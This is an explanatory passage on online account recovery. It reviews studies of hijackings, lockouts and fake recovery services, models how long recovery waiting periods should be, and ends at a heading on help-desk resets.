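Google asked for more when the account had a second factor. Claimants whose browser ruled out the 48-hour route described earlier needed access to the account's own mailbox as well as the registered phone. If their network address was also unfamiliar, Google first made them type in the full phone number. LinkedIn made the same demands whether or not the claim looked suspicious. It always required the second factor after the emailed code, which protected the account from someone who had only the mailbox.

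A waiting period can be more useful if the provider checks each claim for risk, because owners at home get in quickly and only unusual claimants have to wait. But Rao and Sonkeri warn that stalkers and abusive partners can exploit recovery. A partner using the family computer on the home network may look less suspicious than an owner who has just lost a phone abroad, so the provider may not impose a wait.

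### Sessions that survive recovery

Passkeys, which are cryptographic keys stored on a user's devices, are replacing some passwords and are much harder to steal. Users still need account recovery because they can lose their devices. *Evaluation of Account Recovery Strategies with FIDO2-based Passwordless Authentication* (2021) compared 12 ways to recover accounts that use this kind of key. One was a backup password, which attackers can guess if it is simple.

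Rao and Sonkeri argued at the Black Hat conference in August 2025 that most account recovery still depends on email and text messages, even when the sign-in method is modern. They audited 22 of the 200 most visited websites, excluding the top 13, and found at least one weakness in each. They did not publish how many sites had each weakness. The accounts they tested still had passwords, so their warning about passwordless accounts is an extrapolation, but a reasonable one if the recovery channels stay the same.

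One weakness is that some sites kept devices signed in after a successful recovery. If an impostor uses the owner's mailbox to recover an account at such a site while the owner is signed in on a laptop, the laptop stays signed in and the owner may notice nothing. Some sites also let the claimant skip choosing a new password, or choose the old one again, so the owner's password still works. The impostor can then monitor the account for months.

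The same flaw hurts an owner who is recovering a hijacked account. If the site leaves the intruder's session running, the intruder still has access after the owner gets back in. Rao and Sonkeri therefore recommend ending all other sessions and requiring a new password once recovery succeeds. If a false claim succeeded, this would sign the real owner out, but the owner would at least know that something had happened. They advise against ending sessions when somebody starts a claim, since anyone who knew the owner's email address could then sign the owner out at will.

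A waiting period controls only when a claimant gets into an account, so it has no effect on anyone whose existing session survives recovery.

Rao and Sonkeri describe another conflict at sites that do not ask for the second factor during recovery. If the owner and an impostor both have access to the recovery mailbox, they can keep resetting the password on each other until one of them changes the recovery settings and shuts the other out. A delay on such changes, like Google's seven days, would give the owner time to find better evidence, but it would not establish who the owner is.

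Their main remedy is to require two different kinds of evidence for recovery and check them together. This would stop an impostor who has only the mailbox, but it would also lock out an owner who has lost the phone and has only the mailbox left. Amft and colleagues and Gerlitz and colleagues both simulated that situation, so many of the accounts they recovered would have stayed locked under this rule.

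### What hired hackers did

*Hack for Hire* (2019), by Mirian, DeBlasio and colleagues, reports what some criminals did when the researchers hired them, whereas the studies above show what an impostor could do. With Google's cooperation, the researchers invented people with Gmail accounts, websites and associates, and protected each account with codes sent by text message. Posing as customers, they contacted 27 services that offered to break into mailboxes. Ten never replied, and twelve did nothing to the account, including three that were scams. The other five made a real attempt, and three of them signed in.

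None of the five services used a recovery claim. Four sent deceptive emails that led to false Google sign-in pages, and the other sent malicious software. Each attempt involved about ten emails on average, sent over 1 to 25 days. The services that got in asked their victim for the text-message code as well as the password, and often used both within moments. The second factor was still an obstacle, and some services doubled their price when they learned that an account had one.

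Google then searched its records for sign-in attempts by the same three services and identified 372 accounts they had targeted between March and October 2018. It had demanded extra proof every time. The attackers eventually produced a valid code for 34 percent of accounts when Google asked for one sent by text message, and they succeeded for 52 percent when it asked only for the owner's phone number.

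A waiting period on recovery claims would have made no difference to these attacks, because the hackers signed in as the owner. They may have avoided recovery because Google's checks were hard to pass, but five services attacking one provider are too few to tell. Their actions after signing in matter more for waiting periods. They immediately deleted Google's alerts about the new sign-in from the inbox and the bin. The three services also switched off the second factor and removed the recovery phone number, but left the password unchanged. An owner who later lost access could not have relied on the alerts or the old number.

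Delaying what a newly signed-in person can do would have been more useful. Most of the successful hackers used Google's export tool to download the whole mailbox, so a wait before the download could have given the owner time to object. Google has since added further checks on sensitive actions and defences against automated sign-in. Mirian and colleagues considered hardware security keys the best protection against fake sign-in pages, because the owner has no code to type into such a page.

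## What happens to owners who cannot get back in

An owner with a genuine recovery claim can be harmed in three ways. The provider may return the account only after a wait. It may wrongly refuse the claim, leaving the owner to try again with better evidence. Or the owner may run out of evidence and have nobody at the provider willing to consider the case, which makes the lockout permanent. Google has published some figures on delays and refusals. Evidence of permanent lockout comes mostly from complaints and news reports, which show that it happens but not how often.

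### Delays before owners get back in

*Handcrafted Fraud and Extortion* (Bursztein, Benko and colleagues, 2014) describes how criminals hijacked Google accounts by hand, searching the owner's mail for ways to make money from it. Most of the researchers worked at Google, and they used its internal records from 2011 to 2014. These hijackings were rare, at about 9 a day per million active accounts, but they did more damage to each victim than automated attacks did.

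To find out how quickly owners responded, the researchers took 5,000 accounts that Google had returned to their owners after hijackings in November 2012. They measured the time from when Google's systems flagged the account as hijacked to when the owner started the recovery process. This was under an hour in 22 percent of cases and under 13 hours in half. The figures leave out any time the owners then spent waiting for Google, and the sample excludes owners who never got back in.

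Thirteen hours is a long time compared with how quickly hijackers worked. The researchers entered 200 decoy logins into fake Google sign-in pages. Hijackers tried 20 percent of the decoy accounts within 30 minutes and half within 7 hours. Once inside a real account, they took about 3 minutes to decide whether it was worth exploiting, then 15 to 20 minutes to work out how.

The most common method was to email the owner's contacts with a story, such as a robbery on holiday, and ask for a loan. This takes at least two rounds of email, one to ask for help and one to explain how to send the money, so even the quickest scam might need a day or two. A 48-hour wait on the owner's claim could give the hijacker enough time to finish, unless the provider suspended the account in the meantime. The delay also harms other people. Over the following 60 days, hijackers broke into the accounts of victims'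 contacts 36 times as often as those of randomly chosen users.

If no intruder is involved, the harm depends on what the owner needed the account for during the wait. There appears to be no good public figure for the harm that waits alone cause. Apple and Google do not seem to publish how many owners wait, how long they wait on average, or how many give up. Google's 13-hour figure does not help, because it covers only the time before the claim began.

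### What owners get back

An owner may regain an account and find it empty. In October 2011, hijackers deleted the owner's mail in bulk in 46 percent of the cases where they also changed the password. Bursztein and colleagues believe the hijackers did this to stop owners from warning their contacts. Google then added rollback to its recovery process, letting owners restore mail, contacts and settings that a hijacker had deleted or changed. By November 2012, mass deletion had fallen to 1.6 percent of these cases. The share of hijackers who changed the account's recovery options also fell, from 60 to 21 percent.

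The researchers conclude that hijackers stopped deleting mail because deletion no longer worked. They compared about 600 cases from each year without a control group, while Google was also improving its other defences. Still, rollback directly removed the benefit of deletion, and it is hard to think of another reason for such a steep fall in deletions in a year.

Rollback makes a slow recovery less harmful, although it can't bring back money a friend has already sent. It also has to undo changes the owner might not notice. In the 2012 sample, hijackers had set up forwarding rules in 15 percent of accounts and a different reply address in 26 percent. If these settings remain after the recovery, the owner's mail can keep going to the hijacker.

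### Claims that providers wrongly refuse

Bursztein and colleagues also measured how often recovery claims succeeded at Google in February 2013.

| Recovery method | Claims that succeeded | Reasons for failure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text message | 81% | Unreliable delivery in some countries; users who had not meant to choose this option |
| Email to a second address | 75% | Mistyped or outdated addresses; about 5% of messages bounced |
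| Fallback methods | 14% | Forgotten answers and other difficulties with the tests |

The fallback methods were security questions, other tests of knowledge and manual review. Google offered them only when an account had no other recovery option, so the 14 percent success rate applies to the owners who had the least evidence. Some of the failed claims must have come from impostors, whom Google was right to refuse. But even if impostors had made half of the fallback claims and Google had refused every impostor, it would have let in only 28 percent of the owners.

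A failed text message or email is less serious, because the owner may be able to try another method. Email had another problem, because some mail providers gave abandoned addresses to new users. Google estimated in 2014 that this had happened to 7 percent of the secondary addresses it had on file. When Google saw signs that an address had changed hands, it stopped offering email recovery, which protected owners from takeover but took away the only recovery method some of them had.

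These success rates are more than thirteen years old, and Google's recovery process has changed since then. Büttner and Gruschka studied more recently how easily someone can end up needing a fallback. They recruited their 185 Google and Apple users in January 2023, about half in the US and half in Germany. For each person, they listed every combination of devices and passwords that would open the account, then worked out how many things the person would have to lose before none of the combinations worked. For example, someone who can get in with either a phone alone or a remembered password and a tablet can still get in after losing any one of the three.

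Losing the main phone could lock out 10 of the 94 Google users and 16 of the 91 Apple users. Losing some other single thing could lock out one more Apple user. One of the ten Google users needed both the phone and a remembered password, so forgetting the password could also lock that user out. Only 8 of the 94 Google users had backup codes.

The Google figure may be too low, because the calculation leaves out Google's risk checks, which can turn away an owner who has the right phone but an unfamiliar browser. The Apple figure is probably too high, because some of those users had ways back in that the calculation ignores. A provider can't easily warn the people at risk, because it doesn't know whether the user's saved password, code app and phone number are all on the same phone.

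### Who is most likely to be refused

Moving to another country can lock owners out of their accounts even if they have lost nothing. Kocabas, Nandy and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding User's Behavior and Protection Strategy*, interviewed 59 people in Bangladesh, Turkey and the US about their financial, email and social media accounts. Nineteen had lost access to at least one account, and most never regained it. One participant had moved from Asia to the US, where a social network treated the new location as suspicious and asked for proof through a registered phone number, but the participant's new American number was not registered.

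Another participant permanently lost an email account after entering a wrong password from abroad. He had never given the provider a phone number, and calling customer service did not help. He was still reluctant to give online accounts his number because he feared it might leak. About half of the people who lost accounts had forgotten a password and could not get in another way, often because they had also forgotten the answer to a security question or had never set up a recovery factor.

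The sample can't show how common such losses are. Kocabas and colleagues recruited participants partly through personal connections, and most were men under 35. Only four people were over 55, so the interviews provide little evidence about older users.

In *The Nightmare of Google Account Recovery Failures*, Lauren argues that Google's process disproportionately fails older and less technical people. The post gives no data, but the claim is plausible. Someone who set up an account years ago with a relative's help may not know which phone number is on it, or that Google expects users to keep it up to date. Google's disability support team does not fill this gap, since its help page warns that Google's agents "can't help you access your Google Account".

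People whose abuser knows their details may be in the worst position. An abusive partner can look less suspicious to a provider than the owner does, especially if the owner has left home and has a new phone, number and address. In Google's hijacking study, Bursztein and colleagues deliberately excluded every case in which the attacker knew the victim or had physical access to the victim's devices. None of the other studies described above measures how often abuse leads to a lockout.

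### When there is nobody to appeal to

A refused owner can usually try again. Microsoft's recovery form asks for details such as the exact subject lines of past emails, old passwords, and the hardware ID of an Xbox the owner has used often. Microsoft replies within 24 hours, and claimants can submit the form twice a day for as long as they like. Wrong answers do not count against them. But if the owner had turned on two-step verification and has lost every other way to verify their identity, the help page says "we cannot help you, sorry". Microsoft does not allow its support agents to send password reset links or change account details.

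Google also lets owners keep trying. If recovery still fails, Google suggests creating a new account, and it tells users that they cannot phone for help.

According to Google's *Fix error messages*, an owner whose account Google has suspended can sign in to see an explanation and start an appeal. An owner whose recovery claim has failed can't use this appeal because they can't sign in. The suspended user has already shown who they are by signing in, so the appeal is about what they did. Someone reviewing a failed recovery claim would have to decide who the claimant is, which the recovery process could not establish.

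An owner can suffer both a takeover and a lockout. In July 2026, Joshua Khane, a Dutch streamer who had not turned on two-factor authentication, published a message in which Microsoft told him it had closed his account because an intruder had changed its security details. TechSpot (2026) reported that Microsoft told Khane to open a new account and buy his games again. The old account dated from 2001 and held games worth thousands of euros. Microsoft also said it had deleted his stored files, which included baby photographs of his son, and could not recover them because of encryption.

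After Khane's post spread widely, Microsoft reversed the closure it had called permanent and restored the games, files and photographs. Two days later, Xbox's support account on X invited other locked-out customers to send it a direct message, according to GamesRadar+'s *Xbox pledges to help anyone who's lost their account to hackers*.

A Brazilian Xbox user went to court to recover his hijacked account. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft loses Brazilian court case* describes the small-claims ruling, which the user posted online. The court gave Microsoft 15 days to restore the account and awarded him 2,000 reais (about $400). He said he had two-factor authentication. Brazilian small-claims courts charge no fees and do not require a lawyer, so this option is unusually accessible. The ruling sets no precedent, though, and courts elsewhere may rule differently. The same intruder had also tried to take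 the user's account at the games company Ubisoft. Ubisoft asked him to verify his identity and restored that account within an hour, TechSpot reported.

Access to human support is not enough if the staff can't act. *Amazon locked my account after a hacker stole my gift cards* (Elliott, 2026) describes the case of Joanne Crissey, an older customer who says she called Amazon almost daily for more than a month. An intruder had changed the phone number and email address on her account, which held $255 in gift cards. Agents eventually corrected the email address but not the phone number, so she still could not sign in. Each time she called, they promised a solution in 24 to 48 hours. While she was locked out, she received a delivery notice for a parcel she had not ordered. Amazon restored the account soon after Elliott, a consumer advocate, contacted its executive customer service team.

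Publicity seems to have helped in a Google case as well. In November 2026, millions of people saw a post by a developer named Noah saying that Google had banned his account. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, reports that Google restored the account within a day and said that its systems for detecting hijacking had made a mistake. The case was a wrongful suspension rather than a failed recovery claim. Google promised to let more people lift such suspensions themselves with a code sent by text message, but this won't help someone who has lost their phone. A Google DeepMind employee had also publicly promised to fix Noah's problem, whereas Sharma points out that most people have only the appeal form.

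In the Khane, Crissey and Noah cases, the company returned the account after someone took a closer look, so the original refusals were technically avoidable. But reporters and advocates choose cases with a clear victim, and usually hear only the customer's side. These cases don't show how many owners gave up quietly, or how many of the people demanding a second look were impostors.

### What complaint figures show

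In March 2024, 41 state attorneys general wrote to Meta about hijackings on Facebook and Instagram. According to their letter, NAAG's *Meta Account Takeovers and Lockouts* (2024), complaints to the New York attorney general's office about Meta account takeovers rose from 73 in 2019 to 783 in 2023. The office received another 128 in January 2024 alone, about twice the monthly average for 2023.

Other states reported that complaints rose between 2022 and 2023, by 256 percent in Illinois, 270 percent in Pennsylvania, 330 percent in North Carolina and 740 percent in Vermont. The letter doesn't give the numbers behind these percentages. In a small state such as Vermont, a large percentage increase could mean only a few dozen more complaints.

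The complaints quoted in the letter describe lockouts that lasted long after the hijacking. One person sent letters and appeal forms for two years about a disabled 15-year-old account and never got a reply. A business owner got back $500 that a hijacker had spent on advertising, but could no longer reach customers through the business's pages. In several cases, Meta disabled the account because the hijacker's posts or advertisements had broken its rules, so the owner had to deal with both the hijacking and the ban.

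Complaints to a state office are a poor measure of how common the problem is. Most locked-out users probably never think to write to an attorney general, and news coverage can encourage more people to do so. The figures also combine takeovers with the lockouts that follow, and do not show how many owners got back in. Still, a tenfold rise in New York is hard to explain by greater awareness alone. The attorneys general noted that the increase came around the time Meta announced about 11,000 layoffs in November 2022, but said they could not be certain the two were connected. They also objected to the burden on their staff and wrote that they refused to act as Meta's customer service.

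### Fake recovery services

Locked-out owners who ask for help in public attract scammers. Acharya, Sautter and colleagues (2024) measured this in *ScamChatBot* by posting 19,001 messages on X over 101 days, from November 2023 to February 2024. In each message, an invented user complained of being locked out of an account. About two thirds of the posts were about cryptocurrency wallets, and the rest were about Gmail, Facebook, Instagram, YouTube or X.

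The posts drew replies from 11,769 accounts that appeared to belong to scammers. Almost half of the posts about wallets got such a reply, compared with 11 percent of those about ordinary accounts. X later confirmed that more than 80 percent of the suspected accounts had broken its rules. Probably far fewer people ran them, since many of the accounts shared names, descriptions or contact details.

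The researchers then had a chatbot pose as the locked-out user, and 450 of the suspected scammers talked to it. A typical scammer first asked for account details, supposedly to verify the victim, and then demanded money for software or an activation code needed to unlock the account. In 161 conversations the scammer asked for a fee before going further. The median fee was $150, and the highest was $5,700. Scammers who used PayPal told the victim to mark the payment as one to family or friends, which PayPal does not refund.

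Besides fees, 69 scammers asked for the private keys to a wallet, which would let them empty it, and 29 asked for a photo of a passport or driving licence. An impostor could use the photo to support a false recovery claim at a provider that accepts identity documents. Some threatened the invented user when the payment did not arrive. Because every victim was invented, the study shows what scammers offered and demanded, but not how many real owners paid.

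A lack of official help probably makes these offers more convincing. Of the 450 scammers, 137 claimed to be support staff, which would appeal to someone who can't reach the provider. Google warns users to avoid account recovery services, and a user who knows that Google never offers help by phone can recognise a caller who does as a fraud. Xbox invited customers to send it direct messages on X, which helped those it reached but also made an impostor's offer of help there more believable.

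### Why providers limit human appeals

Microsoft says it restricts what its support agents can do in order to protect accounts and their contents. A support agent who can let in an owner without the usual evidence can also let in an impostor with a convincing story. Microsoft openly accepts that this rule locks some owners out.

Bursztein and colleagues at Google made a similar argument about the company's systems for detecting hijackers, calling some false alarms "a fair price to pay" for preventing many hijackings. Their examples of the harm were temporary loss of access and having to answer extra questions. The argument is convincing for harms of that size, but much weaker when the owner permanently loses years of photographs. To justify permanent lockout this way, a provider would need to show how many takeovers the strict rule prevents, and neither company's published explanation gives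 that number.

Human review also costs money, although providers do not seem to publish how much. As a hypothetical example, if a provider has a billion accounts and one in every thousand leads to an appeal each year, reviewing those million appeals at half an hour each would take 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 full-time reviewers. Ten times as many appeals would need about 3,000. The number of appeals could be high, because impostors would appeal too once they knew they could. Google or Microsoft could afford 300 reviewers, but might reasonably hesitate to hire 3,000 for users who pay nothing. That hesitation is harder to justify when the customer has bought thousands of euros' worth of games from the provider.

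Lauren proposed that Google offer extra help to locked-out users and find a way to recover the cost, but says Google never seriously considered the idea. Charging claimants a fee would discourage frivolous appeals and attempts on large numbers of accounts. But an impostor who expected to steal more than the fee would still pay it, and some owners could not afford it.

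## How long a wait should be

Google's holds last from 6 hours to 30 days. The simple model below uses invented costs to illustrate what the choice of length depends on, and it does not describe what any provider does.

### Weighing the wait against takeovers

Let p be the share of claims that are genuine, among those that pass the provider's other checks. Let F(T) be the chance that the real owner objects to a false claim within T hours. Assume for now that nobody objects to a genuine claim. If the wait ends in silence, the chance that the claim is genuine is

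p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − F(T)))

Suppose 95 percent of claims are genuine and owners stop 90 percent of the false ones in time. Out of 1,000 claims, 950 genuine ones and 5 false ones reach the end of the wait, so the risk of a wrong handover falls from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent. The earlier rule about odds still applies, but the share of false claims that owners stop now depends on the length of the wait.

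To choose a length, the provider also needs costs. Let w be the cost to a genuine owner of each hour's wait, and L the cost of a takeover. The average cost per claim is

p·w·T + (1 − p)·L·(1 − F(T))

The first part grows with every hour, and the second shrinks as more owners object, at a rate that depends on how quickly they respond. A convenient assumption is that an owner who has not yet responded has the same chance of responding in each hour. Then F(T) = 1 − exp(−T/τ), where τ is the average response time.

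One more hour of waiting costs p·w and prevents takeovers worth (1 − p)·L·exp(−T/τ)/τ. It makes sense to keep waiting until these two amounts are equal, which happens at

T = τ · ln[(1 − p)·L / (p·w·τ)]

If the result is negative, the best wait is zero.

The closest figure to a measured response time is the 13-hour median for hijacked owners at Google, which corresponds to a τ of 18.8 hours. If a takeover costs $5,000, each hour of waiting costs an owner $2, and 95 percent of claims are genuine, the best wait is 36.6 hours.

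| Wait | Takeovers per 1,000 claims | Cost of waiting | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 50 | $0 | $250,000 |
| 6 hours | 36 | $11,400 | $193,100 |
| 24 hours | 14 | $45,600 | $115,300 |
| 36.6 hours | 7 | $69,500 | $105,200 |
| 72 hours | 1 | $136,800 | $142,200 |
| 1 week | Almost none | $319,200 | $319,200 |

At these costs, a week's wait is worse than no wait, even though it stops nearly every takeover. Small departures from the best length matter less, since a 24-hour wait costs only about 10 percent more than the optimum. Doubling the cost of a takeover lengthens the best wait by just 13 hours, because half of the remaining owners respond in that time. If a takeover costs less than about $714, the provider should not impose a wait.

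### Owners who respond late or never

Real owners' response times vary more than the formula assumes. In the Google sample, 22 percent started recovery within an hour, whereas the formula gives 5 percent. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.4 fits both the one-hour and the 13-hour figures, and it has more quick responders and many more very slow ones. With that curve, the best wait drops from 36.6 hours to about 19, and 45 percent of false claims still succeed. Two data points are not much to fit a curve to, but the 36.6-hour result clearly depends on a guess about slow owners. Google's figures also measured how soon owners reacted to a hijacking, not to a notice about a recovery claim.

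Some owners never see the notice, so waiting longer does not protect them. If 20 percent of owners never see it, 10 of the 50 false claims succeed however long the provider waits, and the risk of a wrong handover never falls below 1 percent. The best wait also drops to about 32 hours, because each hour of waiting prevents fewer takeovers. If 80 percent of owners failed to act, as in the experiment with sign-in notices, the best wait would be about 6 hours.

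So a provider whose notices go unread has good reason to improve them and little reason to lengthen the wait. In the example, a longer wait would save nothing, but cutting the share of unreachable owners from 20 to 10 percent would save about $21,000 per 1,000 claims.

Slower owners justify a longer wait, but with the costs above, the best wait is never more than about 48 hours, whatever the average response time. If owners are slower than that, waiting for them does more harm than the takeovers it would prevent. A month-long hold makes sense only if takeovers are very harmful, waiting does little harm, or the claim is very suspicious.

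A long wait need not burden genuine owners if they have a faster route. *Protecting Quantum Procrastinators with Signature Lifting* (2023) proposes rules for cryptocurrency that thieves with quantum computers might one day be able to steal, and recommends giving owners a full year to challenge a false claim. One reason is that owners may notice late or need time to gather the resources for a challenge. The other is that owners who can spend their coins in another way do not have to wait, and can defeat a false claim by spending them. An owner locked out of a mailbox usually has no such alternative, so a year would be far too long.

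### Objections from the wrong person

Owners sometimes cancel their own claims, for instance through a forgotten tablet that is still signed in. Suppose this happens to 10 percent of genuine claims. An uncancelled claim is still probably genuine, and the risk of a wrong handover rises only from 0.52 to 0.58 percent. But 95 of the 950 owners have to start again, and they may never get in if the same tablet cancels every attempt. A longer wait leaves more chances for that to happen, so the burden on owners grows faster than the length of the wait.

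Intruders who object are a bigger problem. Suppose that in 5 percent of genuine claims an intruder already controls the account and will object. Out of 1,000 claims, intruders would block about 48 genuine ones and real owners would block 45 false ones, so more than half of all objections would come from intruders. If the figure were 1 percent, intruders would make about one objection in six. Apple and Google do not appear to publish the real figure. Unless it is very low, an objection is a good reason to delay the handover but weak evidence that the person objecting is the owner.

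A longer wait does not help in these cases. It gives the intruder more time to object, and more time to use the account.

### Attackers who choose their moment and owners with deadlines

The model assumes that false claims arrive at random, but an impostor who knows the owner could time a claim to start just as the owner boards a long flight or leaves for a hike. The wait then helps only if it outlasts the owner's absence. With the example's costs, extending the wait is worthwhile for an absence of up to about 76 hours. If every impostor could count on a longer absence than that, the best choice in the model would be no wait, and the provider should look for other evidence instead.

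Impostors can also try more than once. Even if owners stop 90 percent of false claims, an impostor who makes ten attempts would have a 65 percent chance of getting in if the attempts were independent. The real chance is probably lower, because an owner who has denied one claim is likely to watch for the next. The provider should also treat a new claim soon after a denial as less likely to be genuine.

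The cost of waiting isn't always steady either. An owner who needs a boarding pass tomorrow may lose little in the first 23 hours and a great deal in the 24th. If all owners had a deadline just after 24 hours, an average loss of $11 from missing it would make a 24-hour wait better than the 36.6-hour one. Deadlines spread over many days would average out to a roughly steady hourly cost, so the simple formula may work for owners as a group but be badly wrong for one of them. The provider could ask claimants about their deadlines, but impostors would also claim to be in a hurry.

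### Why waits should vary with risk

The best wait depends heavily on the share of claims that are genuine. With the other figures unchanged, it is about 5.5 hours if 99 percent of claims are genuine, 66 hours if 80 percent are, and 92 hours if half are. A single wait for everyone is therefore too long for most owners and too short for the most suspicious claims.

Suppose the provider uses each claimant's browser, location and other signals to divide the 1,000 claims into two groups. One group has 800 ordinary-looking claims, of which 4 are false. The other has 200 suspicious-looking claims, of which 46 are false. The best policy is to let the ordinary group in at once and make the suspicious group wait about 69 hours.

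| | Same wait for everyone | Wait only for suspicious claims |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genuine owners who wait | 950, for 36.6 hours | 154, for 69 hours |
| Takeovers | 7 | 5 |
| Total cost | $105,200 | $47,100 |

Sorting the claims reduces the harm from both lockouts and takeovers, which changing the length of a single wait cannot do. The gain comes entirely from the extra information, so it depends on how well the provider sorts the claims. Four of the five remaining takeovers come from claims that looked ordinary, and these could easily include one made by an abusive partner.

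The 154 owners who look suspicious also bear more of the burden. Many of them will be travelling or will have just lost a phone, and an hour without the account may hurt them more than it would hurt the average owner. A provider that knew this would shorten their wait somewhat, but would still have to make them wait longer than an owner at home.

### Credentials that are safe, lost, leaked or stolen

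Researchers on cryptocurrency have studied a related problem more formally. A wallet is a set of rules for spending someone's coins, and it normally has no provider who can reset anything. In place of response times, the research starts from who holds each credential, meaning each key, password or device that counts as evidence of ownership. Eyal (2021), in *On Cryptocurrency Wallet Design*, puts every credential in one of four states:

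| State | Owner has it | Attacker has it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | Yes | No |
| Lost | No | No |
| Leaked | Yes | Yes |
| Stolen | No | Yes |

The security writer Bruce Schneier points out in *A Taxonomy of Access Control* that the same four states apply to accounts in general. A forgotten password counts as lost, a guessed one as leaked, and a phone in a thief's hands as stolen.

A wallet with two keys is a simple example of the tradeoff between lockout and takeover. The wallet works if the owner has enough keys to use it and the attacker does not. Suppose each key has a 10 percent chance of loss, a 2 percent chance of leaking and no chance of theft. A wallet that accepts either key works 95 percent of the time, compared with 88 percent for a wallet with a single key and 81 percent for one that requires both. If leaks were more likely than losses, requiring both would be better.

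Adding a key does not always help. Eyal shows that an owner with two equally reliable keys should use only one if the chance of theft is greater than the difference between the chances of loss and leakage. With three keys, the common practice of requiring any two is best across a wide range of realistic cases. If each key has a 5 percent chance of loss and a 5 percent chance of leaking, a two-of-three wallet fails 1.45 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for a single key.

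Eyal counts lockout and takeover as equally bad, which makes sense for a wallet because the money is gone either way. For a mailbox, one can be much worse than the other. The calculations also assume that keys fail independently, but someone who loses a phone holding the saved password, the code app and the registered number loses all three at once.

### What a time limit adds

These wallets decide as soon as someone presents the keys. Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2024), in *Interactive Multi-Credential Authentication*, study procedures that exchange messages with the people involved before deciding. Their example is a bank that emails a customer about a payment and allows time to cancel it. They consider one procedure better than another if it correctly identifies the owner in every situation where the other does, and in some where the other does not.

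An account with two credentials, a main key and a backup, shows what the extra time can achieve. Each key can be in any of four states, which makes 16 situations. In 9 of these, neither key is safe, so the owner has nothing that the attacker lacks, and no procedure can reliably tell the owner from the attacker. The owner might win in the other 7.

A rule that decides immediately succeeds in at most 4 of the 7 cases. Requiring the main key, for example, fails if the owner has lost it. Suppose instead that the provider accepts a claim made with either key but waits for competing claims before deciding. It ranks both keys together above the main key alone, and the main key alone above the backup alone. An owner who has lost the main key but kept the backup safe gets in, because nobody makes a stronger claim. If the main key has leaked but the backup is safe, the owner presents both keys and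 outranks the attacker, who has only the main key.

This procedure succeeds in 6 of the 7 situations. It fails only if the main key is stolen and the owner has only the backup. No ranking can fix that without creating the opposite failure, because ranking the backup higher would let a thief who stole it take the account.

An earlier version by Maram, Kelkar and Eyal (2022) gives an upper limit, for any number of credentials, on how many situations a procedure can handle, and describes three types of procedure that reach it. With up to three credentials, these are the only procedures that no other can improve on. Its practical recommendations include giving some credentials priority in access to bank accounts and using "sticky" security notifications. Judging by the name, these stay in view until someone deals with them, which would have helped against the hired hackers who deleted Google's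 alerts.

All of this assumes what computer scientists call a synchronous network, in which every message arrives within a known time limit. For account recovery, that limit has to include the time the owner takes to see the notice and respond.

### When an objection may arrive too late

*Asynchronous Authentication* (Mouallem and Eyal, 2023) assumes that every message eventually arrives but sets no limit on how long it takes. A procedure succeeds in a situation only if the owner wins regardless of what the attacker does or how long messages take.

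A waiting period then loses its advantage, because the provider can't distinguish an owner who has nothing to say from one whose objection is late. Imagine two claims made with only the backup key:

- The owner has lost the main key and makes a genuine claim. Nobody objects.
- An attacker has stolen the backup and makes a false claim. The owner objects immediately with the main key, but the objection is still on its way when the wait ends.

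The provider has received the same messages in both cases, so it has to make the same decision. If it hands over the account, it is wrong in the second case. If it refuses to act on silence, the owner in the first case never gets in. Lengthening the wait does not help, since the objection could always take longer to arrive.

Mouallem and Eyal prove a general version of this. For any procedure, however many questions and waits it includes, some fixed rule about credentials succeeds in at least the same situations. Such a rule might be "the password and the phone" or "any two of these three keys".

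The proof simplifies the procedure one step at a time. It first replaces the exchange with a single message from each side, from which the provider can work out how the exchange would have gone. An attacker can't win the simplified procedure in any situation the original handled, because the attacker could then have won the original by acting while the owner's messages were late. Next, the proof removes everything from the messages except the credentials, since anyone can produce the rest. Random choices don't help either. Finally, an owner who can get in with some credentials can still get in with more, so the procedure reduces to a list of credential combinations that are sufficient to get in.

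In the example with two keys, the best possible rule succeeds in 4 situations without the time limit, instead of 6 with it. No fixed rule is best in every circumstance. Any two different rules, except those that accept everyone or nobody, each succeed in some situation where the other fails. Choosing between them requires estimates of how often each credential is lost, leaked or stolen.

Waiting periods can still be useful despite the theorem, which concerns guaranteed success under every possible delay. By that standard, even a wait that stops 99.9 percent of false claims is a failure. In practice most emails arrive in seconds, and a provider can reasonably accept a small risk. Mouallem and Eyal justify their assumption with sign-ins and small payments, where nobody would wait for the owner to read an email. Recovery is rarer, and a wait of a day or two is often tolerable. But the theorem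 shows that all of a waiting period's extra security depends on the assumption that an objection will arrive in time.

Schemes that ask the claimant for no evidence, like the design by Orsini and others, depend completely on that belief. *Reactive key-loss protection in blockchains* (2021) applies the same idea to cryptocurrency addresses. Being the first to know that a key is lost may give the owner a head start on a claim, but it does not prevent an objection from arriving too late.

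### Better rules instead of longer waits

If objections are unreliable, a provider can improve the combination of evidence it asks for. Mouallem and Eyal wrote a program that searches for good combinations. Traditionally, correct answers to security questions could replace the password. The program instead produced a combination that requires the answers in addition to at least half of the stronger credentials. In their calculations, adding two questions this way made failures about ten times rarer, even though attackers could guess each answer 30 percent of the time.

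That result assumes that owners never forget their answers. Google's data showed that many do, so requiring the answers would lock out far more owners than the calculation allows for. The recommendation may therefore be wrong for real users even if the mathematics is right.

Few researchers have measured how often people lose or leak credentials, and Eyal calls such studies "critically missing". *SoK: Cryptographic Key Recovery for Cryptoasset Custody and Financial Technologies* (Becerra Sanchez, Iannillo and State, 2026) reviewed 77 papers on recovering keys, only three of which included a user study. None of the three tested how people behave during a theft or when a provider has locked them out.

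Apple and Google could fill part of the gap from their own records, because they know when they sent each notice and when someone denied the claim. A count of denials would miss owners who never noticed a false claim and include intruders who denied genuine ones. To correct for both errors, the companies would have to investigate disputed claims and later reports of takeovers, then compare the results with how long each claimant had waited.

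## Support resets as a way around the wait

A support reset is a change of password or sign-in method that a help desk, staffed by people or run by an AI assistant, makes at a claimant's request. An impostor who gets one can skip the rest of the recovery process and may get in immediately, before the owner hears anything.

Suppose a provider's week-long hold lets owners stop 45 of 50 false claims. Its help desk can reset accounts without the hold, and wrongly does so for one impostor in five. If all 50 impostors call the help desk instead, 10 get in rather than 5, and a longer hold would not have stopped any of them. An impostor who is turned away can also call again and try a different employee.

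A support reset can defeat a second factor in the same way. A hardware key protects its owner from fake sign-in pages, but not from a support agent who removes the key from the account.

### Help desks that handed over access

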